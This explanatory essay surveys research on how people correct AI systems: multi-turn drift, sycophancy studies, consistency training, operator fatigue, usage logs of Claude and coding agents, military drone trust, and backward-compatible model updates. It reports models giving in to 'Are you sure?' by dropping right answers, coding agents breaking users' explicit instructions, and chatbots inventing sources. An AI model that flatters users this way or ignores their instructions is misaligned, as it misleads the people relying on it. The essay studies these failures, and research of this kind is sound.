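Training can remove much of the problem, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught models to wait or ask when information was missing. They then trained each model to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have answered the same request in one message. On school mathematics, this brought five models to 92–100% of their single-message performance. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models evidently had the ability already.

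### What "improve this" does over twelve rounds

An operator who asks for "a better plan" is asking for a change without saying what was wrong with the last one. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested what happens when someone keeps making such requests. They gave four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b) 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, programming and advanced mathematics.

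After the first answer, a program repeated one request for 11 more rounds. Some requests were vague, such as "improve it", "make it better" or "refine it". Others named a goal, such as a more practical idea, faster code or a fuller explanation of each mathematical step.

In programming, further rounds of correction mostly made the code worse. Claude's first programs passed up to 90% of the tests, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth round. When requests were vague, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Specific requests changed the quality they named but did not keep the code correct. Asking for readability kept the code readable, while asking for speed made it far too elaborate for the problem.

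The researchers measured how far ideas strayed as

drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the first answer and the current one.

When the request was for novelty, Claude's ideas reached a drift score of 0.73 and Llama's only 0.38. A high score is a fault only if the user wanted to keep the original idea. Llama's answers grew to more than 16 times their original length while mostly repeating earlier phrases. Requests for novelty made ideas more original at first but less feasible later. When asked for practicality, Claude was producing clear, feasible ideas by the eighth round.

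Mathematics was the exception, because accuracy rose in the later rounds. The wording of the request made a large difference for Llama, which started at 6.9%.

| Request repeated to Llama | Accuracy after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| Elaborate on each step | about 82% |
| Make it better | about 44% |
| Improve it | about 34% |
| Use a different method | at most 22% |
| Refine it | at most 16% |

The 82% figure is hard to believe. The problems were olympiad-level, and Llama, the smallest model, scored higher than Claude, which reached 76% with the same request. Another language model graded the answers, and it may have given longer explanations higher grades. The programming results don't have this weakness, because the researchers ran the code against tests.

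The study also made drift more likely than it would be in an ordinary chat, because after the first round the model received its previous answer and the new request but not the original task. A model can easily introduce errors into a program if it no longer has a description of what the program should do.

### Giving way to a wrong correction

A system can also abandon a correct answer because the operator questions it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a language model's tendency to side with its user. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) links it to training on human ratings, since people tend to favour responses that agree with them.

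In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and then repeatedly asked "Are you sure?" Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45% after the first "Are you sure?" and stayed low. In one exchange, the model correctly answered that Canada is not part of the United Kingdom, then apologised and said that it is.

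About 32.5% of answers changed from right to wrong, and 12.5% from wrong to right. If these are shares of all the answers, about 46% of right answers became wrong (*b* ≈ 0.46) and about 42% of wrong answers became right (*f* ≈ 0.42). At those rates, asking the question could help only a system that was right less than 47% of the time. Repeating it would move accuracy towards 47%, which is close to where the model's accuracy stayed.

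Repeating the original question instead raised accuracy from 69.1% to 74.2% over ten rounds. Krishna and colleagues suspected that apologies led the model to change its answer, because it apologised every time someone asked "Are you sure?" But it also apologised in 44% of its replies to the repeated question, and accuracy still rose. The expression of doubt seems to have lowered accuracy, whether or not the apologies contributed.

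GPT-3.5 is out of date, and more recent measurements are lower but not negligible. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, and that a false assertion by the user changed 15% to 34%. Right judgements became wrong at rates of 13% to 27.5%, and the rate for o3, a reasoning model, was 18%.

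These rates depend heavily on the question. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* tested eight models and found that they almost always held to well-established facts. On logic puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it required more clues. The style of pressure mattered much less. Plain repetition led to agreement 15.0% of the time, and emotional appeals and bad arguments did so slightly less often. The operator is therefore most likely to get false agreement on claims that are hard to check, and she may be unable to check them herself.

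*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a simple count of changed answers does not distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to pressure. It also found that a mildly worded opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when the model was nearly undecided than when it was certain. Changing a nearly undecided answer is often reasonable. If the operator says that the footbridge is further north and the software had little evidence of its location, the software should give her statement some weight.

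It is less clear whether challenging a model without offering a new answer ever helps. In *Not One Belief* (2026), such challenges turned right answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones, so *f* was close to zero. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that they can lead a model to correct itself if it can reason before answering. An operator who demands a quick yes or no may therefore lose right answers without getting wrong ones corrected.

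### Training models to hold their ground

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes one way to reduce sycophancy. The researchers take a question and add a hint that the user prefers a wrong answer, for example "I like answer A", where A is "2 + 2 = 5". They then train the model to give the response it gave without the hint. Because the target responses come from the model itself, the training doesn't teach it to imitate an older, weaker model.

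A model trained to resist users may also resist good corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures unsupported yielding and rational updating separately. Unsupported yielding means abandoning a right answer when the user pushes back without new information. Rational updating means replacing a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. A system that never changed its answers would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second completely. As the title indicates, some methods that reduce yielding also reduce updating.

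*Pigeonholing* (2026) proposes training a model both to improve its answers over several attempts and to cope with users' mistakes. This is the better goal for an operator who gives corrections, because she needs a system that changes its plan when she is right but not when she is wrong.

### How much is the system's agreement worth?

Suppose the operator tells the drone's software that the footbridge is further north than the map shows. She is only 50% sure, and the software replies that she is right. How much her confidence should rise depends on how often the software would have agreed if she had been wrong.

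| The software accepts wrong corrections | Her confidence if it agrees | Her confidence if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 95% | 5% |
| 25% of the time | 79% | 6% |
| 95% of the time | 50% | 50% |

The table assumes that the software accepts 95% of right corrections. In the last row, it accepts wrong corrections just as often, so its reply is no evidence of whether the operator is right. An operator who doesn't know this may treat each "you're right" as confirmation and become more certain of a mistaken mental model with every round. If the software learns from corrections, it may also apply her mistake to next week's searches. In the middle row, agreement is weak evidence that she is right, but if the software objects, that is strong evidence of a mistake, and she should check the map again before repeating the correction.

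The system may also agree with a correction it hasn't understood, so the operator learns more from its next map than from its reply. If that map shows a different river, she can see whether the system applies the correction to other rivers too.

She can get better evidence by hiding her own view. Instead of saying that the bridge is further north, she could open a new session and ask where it is, or describe both locations without saying which she thinks is right. She could also give the software a few corrections she knows are false, in a session she plans to discard. If it accepts most of them, its agreement is weak evidence that her other corrections are right.

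### When the operator gets tired

The quality of a correction also depends on the person giving it. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) examines how that quality changes over a long session. Participants had 30 minutes to review up to 100 short video clips, each with a description that might contain mistakes. The analysis included 136 people, mostly of student age, who took part for extra course credit.

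Each person used one of four methods throughout. They judged the whole description right or wrong, selected the wrong words, replaced the wrong words, or wrote whatever they liked. The researchers divided each description into parts, such as the person, the action, the object and the place, and scored the feedback as

quality = parts handled correctly ÷ parts in the description.

Judging the whole description was the fastest method, and selecting words was faster than replacing words or writing free text. People sped up with all four methods, mostly after the first 25 clips. Free text had the highest quality for the first 75 clips, but in the last 25 its quality fell sharply, below that of selecting or replacing words, which stayed more consistent. Free text also became faster than replacing words in the last 25 clips, which suggests that people were writing less carefully.

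The scoring favours free text, because people who judged the whole description could score only 0 or 1, while people who wrote freely could score more than 1 by adding accurate details. Some of the late fall in scores may mean that the people writing freely stopped adding these details, which is less serious than missing mistakes. Tiredness and boredom are likely explanations, but the researchers didn't measure them. People who expect to use the improved system themselves might keep up the effort for longer.

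Shahriari and colleagues then tested whether more detailed feedback helped two video models judge descriptions. Accuracy was 40% for both models without feedback, 80% and 65% with simple right-or-wrong judgements, and 90% and 75% with free text. But the prompts included the person's feedback, so a model could do well by reading that person's verdict instead of checking the video. The test also used only ten clips, and it doesn't show how much a model would learn from a lasting correction of each kind.

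The drone operator can probably justify writing a sentence of explanation for each of the first few bad plans. If she has dozens to review, she may correct them more reliably by marking or redrawing the wrong part of the map. Taking a break may help more than either method.

### When to start afresh

Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating what the user had said. The table compares both with a spread-out conversation that repeats nothing and with the full list in one message. Scores are averages over the four tasks with clearly right or wrong answers.

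| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Spread out, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Spread out, then restated in full at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Listed in full in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

In the last two rows, the model has the full list of requirements just before it answers. One of the two conversations also contains the model's earlier attempts, and it scored 14 to 18 points lower. Laban and colleagues explain that their final message told the model those attempts were wrong, but the attempts still influenced its answer. Warning the model in advance that details would arrive gradually raised scores by only about 1%.

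They therefore advise users to ask the software to summarize everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that summary. The operator should first check the summary and delete anything the software added. The summary may also contain the same misreading that spoiled the old conversation. If she has the patience, a list she writes herself is safer.

A failed correction may mean the conversation is lost, but one failure can be bad luck. Suppose one conversation in five is lost, and a clear correction works 20% of the time in lost conversations and 80% of the time in others. After one failed correction, the chance that the conversation is lost rises from 20% to 50%. After a second failure, it rises to 80%, and a third correction has only about a one-in-three chance of working.

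A restart takes longer than a short correction, so the comparison should include time. If each try has the same chance of success, the expected time is

time per try ÷ chance of success.

If each correction takes one minute and works 20% of the time, repeating corrections until one works takes five minutes on average. Restarting is faster if each restart takes three minutes and works 80% of the time, since that averages less than four minutes. But if corrections work half the time, they take two minutes on average, and the operator should keep correcting rather than restart.

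Starting again is most useful when the same fault returns after a clear correction, when the system keeps building on an assumption the operator never made, or when she can now state in one message what she worked out over several. Continuing is better when the fault is small and easy to point to, or when earlier replies contain work she wants to keep. The code tasks in Li and colleagues' experiment show the disadvantage of discarding such work. She can sometimes avoid losing it by copying the last good version into the new conversation along with a full instruction, which the models in Javaji and colleagues' study lacked.

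This applies to systems that keep context. A static system doesn't retain corrections, so there is nothing to clear. A learning system may still be affected by a bad correction after the operator starts a new session. She then needs a way to undo the correction, and if the software doesn't offer one, she should be more careful about giving corrections she isn't sure of.

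## How do people correct AI assistants and agents in everyday use?

In most experiments, the researchers choose the task and know the right answer. AI companies have records of people working on tasks they chose themselves, but these records rarely show whether an answer was right or what the person expected. Three of the most detailed studies of such records come from Anthropic, which was studying the use of its own Claude models. All three are correlational, so they can't show that one thing causes another. None tested whether users could predict what Claude would do, so they can't show how well people came to understand it.

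### Refining an answer and questioning it

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January. It defined fluency as showing behaviours from a list of 24 that it takes to represent safe and effective use of AI. A Claude model marked each of the 11 behaviours that can appear in a chat as present or absent in every conversation.

One of the eleven, "iteration and refinement", appeared in 85.7% of conversations. It means building on earlier exchanges to refine the work instead of accepting the first response and moving on to a new task. The definition covers both input revision and correction, so it includes asking for a friendlier tone as well as pointing out a wrong date. The sample included only substantive conversations with several exchanges, so it excluded people who asked one question and stopped.

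Conversations with refinement averaged 2.67 of the other behaviours, compared with 1.33 for the rest. Users in these conversations were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic therefore advises people to treat a first response as a starting point.

That may be good advice, but a longer conversation gives people more chances to show every behaviour. If someone questions the reasoning in a fraction *q* of their messages, the chance that they do so at least once in *n* messages is

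1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each message has a 2% chance of questioning an answer, the chance that at least one does is 6% in a conversation of three messages and 18% in one of ten. Length alone could explain a ratio of 5.6 only if conversations with refinement had more than 5.6 times as many messages, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. Harder tasks may also lead people both to refine an answer and to question it.

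Users directed the work more but questioned it less when Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. In these conversations, about one in eight of the total, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the work. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

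People may assume that a polished document is finished, much as people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment checked less after answering a question. They may also test code or show the document to a colleague, which a chat log doesn't record. For some products, such as a web page design, factual precision may matter less.

### When something goes wrong

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, outside researchers Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May, and Anthropic had a model answer them. The researchers defined friction as any event that slows a user's progress toward a goal, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. In 42% of those, the user and Claude both contributed to the friction, typically because a vague request led Claude to misread what the user wanted.

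Users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. They repaired the problem directly in 49.7%, for example by correcting the output or supplying missing material, and reworded or repeated the request in 22.3%. Repairs led to clarification, refinement or learning 61.8% of the time, rising to 76.8% when users corrected a factual error and 81.5% when they challenged the model's reasoning. Rewording more often left people confused or stuck.

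People who reword their requests would not necessarily do better by challenging the model instead. They may be unable to tell what went wrong, whereas someone who corrects a factual error already knows something about the answer. A challenge can also seem to work because the model changed its answer to agree with the user, whether or not the user was right.

The researchers received only grouped results, so they couldn't read the conversations to check. They had tested each question on ten public conversations. The model's answers matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they revised the questions until every answer matched. Because they used those examples to revise the questions, the perfect match is weak evidence that the model was accurate on a quarter of a million other conversations. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges, in an August account of this and two other outside projects, that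 some questions that worked on public conversations produced misleading categories on Claude's.

Logs are even less informative about mistakes that users don't mention. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63% of them as containing a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. Many users had sent only one message, but among longer conversations with a failure, the share with no sign of a problem was still 50%.

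Newer models failed less often on a sample of the same requests. Potts and Sudhof report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but their test could hardly have shown otherwise, because no user saw the new responses.

### Letting a coding agent run

People can also intervene by stopping a coding agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. At the time, users had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 used it in over 40%.

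Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

As users gain experience, automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, and interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic thinks interruptions rise because experienced users supervise differently. A newcomer who checks every action in advance rarely needs to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but it probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If people's habits under each setting stay the same and all sessions have about the same number of turns, it could do so only if people interrupted in 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when not. If the real difference is smaller,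 experienced users must also be interrupting more for other reasons, such as attempting harder tasks or noticing problems sooner.

The experienced users may also be different kinds of people from the new ones. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. If 70% of new users were cautious and approved automatically in 10% of sessions, while the other 30% were enthusiasts who did so in 45%, the average for new users would be 20.5%. If cautious people made up only 5% of those who reached 750 sessions, the average for that group would be 43%, even if no individual user's habits had changed.

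To show that trust was better calibrated, the study would need evidence that people let the agent run on tasks it handled well and stopped it on tasks it didn't. People's reasons for interrupting are only a rough guide to this. According to Claude's classification, people stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Less often, they stopped it because they already had enough help or had changed their requirements.

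Figures from Anthropic's own staff give slightly more direct evidence of whether people's trust matches the agent's reliability. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Calibrated trust would produce this pattern, but so would people reacting to each failure as failures became less frequent. The study is better evidence of a change in how people supervise the agent than of a change in how well their trust matches its reliability.

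Interruptions are only a small part of how people correct coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of turns they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Someone who rarely interrupts may object only after the agent has finished. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic had found that it asked more often than users interrupted.

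Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of the same dataset. Most problems had no visible resolution in the log. Of those that did, 91% were resolved after the user objected and only 3% by the agent correcting itself. This gap is partly due to the method, because the researchers counted a problem only if the user had objected to it.

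They also found that a session was more likely to have a problem if the previous session on the same project had one (52%, compared with 34% if it didn't). Some projects may be harder than others, and some users quicker to object, so this doesn't prove that corrections failed to last. But the most common problem was that the agent broke an explicit instruction, sometimes even after the user had repeated it.

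The February study would be hard to repeat now because an automated check has replaced manual approval as the default on several plans since August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Do people get better with experience?

In *Learning curves*, its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude rated the longer-standing users' conversations as successful about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points after also accounting for the model, the type of use and the country.

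People who had used Claude longer were also more likely to refine their work with it and less likely to hand over a whole task. Anthropic had earlier suggested that experienced users might delegate more, as they seem to do with the coding agent.

These results are consistent with people learning to use Claude better. But people who found it unhelpful may have left within six months, and those who signed up early may have been more skilled from the start. Time since signing up also doesn't measure practice, because someone could have opened an account a year ago and used it twice.

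A user's knowledge of the task may matter, as well as experience with the system. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using Claude to rate how well each user seemed to know the task. When a session ran into trouble, experts succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of these sessions, and everyone else did so in 5% to 7%.

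An accountant who knows what a program should calculate can correct it without understanding how the agent works. However, the expertise rating depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so people whose corrections succeeded may have been rated more expert because of them.

### Why people give poor feedback

The usage records show how often people respond to a problem, but not why they so often respond badly. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in only 4%, some of it no more specific than "wrong". The AI Fluency Index has a far higher figure, 85.7%, but it counted requests for further changes, a much broader category than feedback on an answer, and left out the shortest conversations.

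The researchers interviewed 16 people for half an hour each to find out what stops people from giving better feedback. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research, while the other five mostly used them for simpler tasks. The researchers compared the interviewees' accounts with the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, which ask speakers to be relevant, truthful, clear and as informative as necessary. They identified four barriers, each involving failures by both the user and the chatbot.

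| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Drifts from the goal or ignores a constraint | Starts again or gives up |
| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Skips checking |
| Communication | Doesn't ask about an unclear request | Struggles to say what is wrong |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out or makes unrequested changes | Gives too little detail, such as "try again" |

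One participant admitted, "out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it". Another said that if a task took seven prompts, they probably wouldn't try it again. Some of the less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback. In a usage log, any of these people might look satisfied with the answer.

The interviewees described repeating or rewording a request as a common first step, but Shao and colleagues found direct repair more than twice as common. People may remember their most frustrating conversations best, and 16 interviews can't establish how often people use each approach. The interviews are more useful for explaining why someone who knows an answer is wrong might still send a correction that doesn't help.

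The researchers then tested whether a different interface would help. Twenty people each wrote two documents, such as a fellowship application. They wrote one with ChatGPT and the other with a version that let them comment on particular passages, compare drafts and get help wording their feedback. With the extra tools, 58% of the feedback referred to the goal, up from 32%, and 91% was specific about what to change, up from 66%, but the feedback was not significantly clearer.

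People also wrote more than twice as much per message, though some of the extra length may have been passages that the interface attached to their comments. Nine of the 20 felt that it was still up to them to find the right feedback. Participants rated their documents about the same with either interface, at 3.9 out of 5. The better feedback may not have improved the writing, or 20 people's ratings of their own work may have been too rough to show an improvement.

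## Does what operators learn carry over to real missions and new versions?

The drone operator might practise on a simulator for a month before a real search, or come back from leave to find that someone has updated the software. Either way, she will rely on a mental model and a level of trust that she formed under different conditions, and they will serve her well only as far as the drone still behaves as it did then.

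### Training a robot in a game

*This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a master's thesis by a US Marine Corps major, tested whether Marines would trust a ground robot more if they believed they had trained it. Forty infantry Marines in North Carolina first played a video game in which they drove a model of the robot through hallways, rooms and a courtyard. The researchers told 19 of them that the robot was learning from their driving, and the game showed these Marines a neural network diagram that updated after each exercise. The other 21 played the same game to learn what the robot could do. The researchers told them that its autonomous mode was the best in Silicon Valley.

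The training was staged, since the game recorded nothing and a hidden person drove the robot during the live task. For the Marines who thought they had trained the robot, the driver copied four of their habits from the game, such as how fast they crossed the courtyard and whether they peered into a room before entering. The other group's robot behaved the same way every time. The experiment therefore tests what happens when people *believe* they have trained a robot and then see it copy a few of their habits.

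Before the live task, each Marine chose between autonomous mode and remote control. If a Marine chose remote control, the researchers pretended that the controller was broken, so everyone used autonomous mode. The robot then scouted a courtyard and a building while the Marine counted red blocks on another screen, a stand-in for a squad leader's other duties. Someone who trusts a robot should be able to leave it alone, so the Marines wore glasses that tracked how often they looked at the robot's video feed. Afterwards they answered a 12-question survey on trust.

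| | Believed they had trained the robot | Learned what the robot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in the game | 1,150 seconds | 898 seconds |
| Chose autonomous mode | 12 of 19 | 9 of 21 |
| Average looks at the robot's video | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Average trust rating (1–7) | 4.79 | 4.96 |

Only the difference in game time was statistically significant, and even that evidence is weak. The reported *p* of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which tests for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. The reported degrees of freedom also suggest that the comparison included only about half of the Marines.

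Yurkovich suggests that the extra time and the choices of mode may mean people prefer a robot they have trained. The choices lean that way (63% against 43%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Yurkovich had planned for only 50 in total, and lost ten to a snowstorm and the Marines' training schedule.

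The trust ratings are more informative. They are compatible with trust being anywhere from 0.7 points lower to about a third of a point higher among the Marines who thought they had trained the robot. But everyone gave these ratings after watching the robot work, which may have mattered more than what they had believed during the game. Praising the other group's software could also have hidden a benefit. The study didn't ask Marines to predict what the robot would do, so it can't show whether their understanding carried over.

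An earlier study by Gutzwiller and Reeder, which Yurkovich describes, did use software that learned from people. Participants taught a program to plan searches, and later compared plans from programs that people had helped to train with plans from programs that had learned alone. They chose the plans from the human-trained programs more often but trusted them less. Other participants had trained those programs, so the result doesn't show how far people trust programs they trained themselves.

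### How the US Air Force plans to build trust

The US Air Force is preparing pilots to fly with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones that accompany crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July 2026 that operators must build a basis for trust over time (Defense News, 2026). He thinks the best way to learn to use the drones is in simulators with a person at the controls, because they allow many more trials than flying does. He said that in simulated battles, pilots with the drones were beating pilots without them and losing no crewed fighters.

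Practice in the air is increasing too. Tran, in *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*, reports that an experimental unit has been flying prototypes, partly to give their developers direct feedback from operators. In September, Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that the drones would join crewed aircraft in the Emerald Flag exercise. Kendall worries that the service might use early setbacks in such exercises as an excuse to retreat.

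Simulators can calibrate a pilot's trust only if the drone is about as reliable in the simulator as in the air. Suppose it makes good decisions 95% of the time in the simulator but 80% of the time in real flights, where the weather is worse and opponents do things nobody programmed. A pilot who has seen 100 simulated decisions and 20 real ones, and counts them all equally, will expect good decisions 92.5% of the time. If she gives each simulated decision a tenth of the weight of a real one, she will expect 85%, which is much closer to the real rate. Kendall sees the large number of trials as an advantage of simulators, but it can make the error harder to correct, because real flights take so long to outnumber the simulated ones.

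Besides practice, getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine and permissions, according to Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that operators will have no reason to trust an autonomous wingman unless they get guidance on how it behaves. MeriTalk reports that Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, puts more weight on leadership, culture and risk management than on technical transparency. Good leadership may well get pilots to try a drone they would otherwise leave on the ground. But if they trust it because of their commander's enthusiasm rather than its performance, their trust will match the drone's reliability only if the commander's does.

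Some people in the industry expect operators to step back as trust grows. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the counter-drone company Epirus, thinks people should at first be "in the loop" but eventually just start the system and stay outside the loop. When many drones attack at once, operators may not have time to do more than that. However, an operator outside the loop sees fewer of the system's decisions, so she could miss a decline in its reliability unless someone reviews its decisions afterwards.

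### Battle plans that change with comments

Military researchers have also built planning software that lets users revise plans by commenting on them repeatedly. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), whose title abbreviates "course of action", describes a system that gives a version of GPT-4 extracts from military doctrine and the details of a mission. The model proposes several plans within seconds. A commander picks one, comments on it in ordinary language and gets a revised plan, and can repeat this until the plan is acceptable.

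The researchers tested the system in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The mission was to move 16 units across a river by several bridges, destroy the defenders and seize an objective. The enemy followed simple rules, mostly waiting at fixed positions. For each version of the system, the researchers generated five plans and simulated each one ten times.

Average scores rose after the first comment and again after the second, while the spread of scores narrowed. The best version scored 3.4% lower than a human expert who played the mission 15 times. It also lost more friendly units than the expert or the other AI systems in the comparison. The researchers think this may be because their system gave each unit one order at the start, while the others could adjust throughout the battle.

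No commander used the system as intended in the test. To keep the comparison consistent, the researchers gave the same two comments on every plan. One told both aircraft to attack the enemy aircraft. The other sent the scout to a particular bridge and split most of the remaining units into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. The higher scores therefore show that the software could use two good pieces of advice, but not that a commander would know what advice to give. The researchers also didn't test putting the same advice in the original request, which might have done just as well without extra rounds.

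The 50 simulations per version also provide less evidence than 50 independent runs would. The game is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan tend to turn out alike, and each average depends largely on five plans. The study didn't measure whether anyone trusted the system or could predict its revisions.

### When a better version makes the team worse

Kendall also recalled a flight in an F-16 that engineers had modified with AI. The testers collected data in the air, ran a million simulations and adjusted the software overnight, and were ready to fly again the next day. Anyone who flew on both days would have brought expectations from the old version of the software to the new one.

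Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate version of a system can still make the person and the system perform worse as a team. In their example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps accepting its advice where it is now least reliable.

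Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right.

An update could raise the number of cases a system gets right from 80 to 85 out of 100, but make it get 10 of the original 80 wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 |

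The compatibility is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. It can't be calculated from accuracy alone. An update that raised accuracy from 80% to 85% could have a compatibility of 100%, if it only fixed errors, or as low as 81.25%, if all 15 of its errors were new.

In the assembly-line game with Marvin, a player gains 4 cents for accepting a right judgement, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for overriding. With these payoffs, a player who knew exactly when the old version failed would accept its 80 correct judgements and earn $3.20. If she kept the same habits after the update, she would accept 70 right judgements and the 10 new errors, and earn $1.20. Once she had learned exactly when the new version fails, she would earn $3.40.

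The update costs the operator 2 cents a round while she keeps her old habits and gains her only 0.2 cents a round once she has changed them. She therefore needs ten rounds with the new habits to make up for each round with the old ones. If the update had only fixed errors, she would have kept earning $3.20 without learning anything, and could have reached $3.40 by noticing where the system had improved.

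Bansal and colleagues tested such a change in the game. People played 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after round 75. For some players the update was compatible, meaning that the new errors were a subset of the old ones (for example, Marvin had failed on all blue squares and now failed only on small ones). For others it was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. Compared with no update, players did better after a compatible update but worse after an incompatible one, even though Marvin had become more accurate. The paper presents this result in a graph, without the number of players or a statistical test, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

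New errors do the most harm where the operator has stopped checking. If the rescue team always searches woods on foot, an update that makes the drone worse under trees does them little harm. Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally* compatible if it is still right in every case where the old version was right and a particular user trusted it. The score above counts all new errors equally because a developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them has learned.

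### What compatibility costs

Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. All six new models ranked cases by risk better than the old ones, but their compatibility, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest score was for a model of hospital deaths. These scores may be unusually low, because the changes were larger than most updates to a working product and a model trained on only 200 examples may have been right partly by luck.

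Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. The researchers added a penalty for new errors:

new loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on the cases the old version got right.

When *λ* is 0, this is ordinary training. When it is 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts twice. As the researchers raised *λ*, compatibility at first improved with little loss of accuracy, but further improvements reduced accuracy more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old model was less accurate and the new one also learned from its poor estimates.

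Developers can also limit new errors by setting a maximum rate for them during training, or by keeping the old model and choosing between its answers and the new model's case by case, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes.

Whether compatibility is worth the loss of accuracy depends on who uses the system. Experienced users benefit from compatibility until they have learned the new version, which may take weeks, but new users never learned the old one, so they get only the lower accuracy. A developer could reasonably accept a large loss for a system with a few expert operators who can't easily retrain, and only a small loss for a product that gains most of its users after the update. Explaining the change to users could reduce the need to give up accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues point out that updates may be frequent and their effects hard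 to summarise.

### New versions of language models

In recent work on language models, a negative flip is a case that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that become wrong in the new version. This rate is therefore 100% minus the compatibility score, or 12.5% in the example above. As the title indicates, there was no universal signal that predicted which answers would flip, so a user can't count on a general warning that a particular answer has become unreliable.

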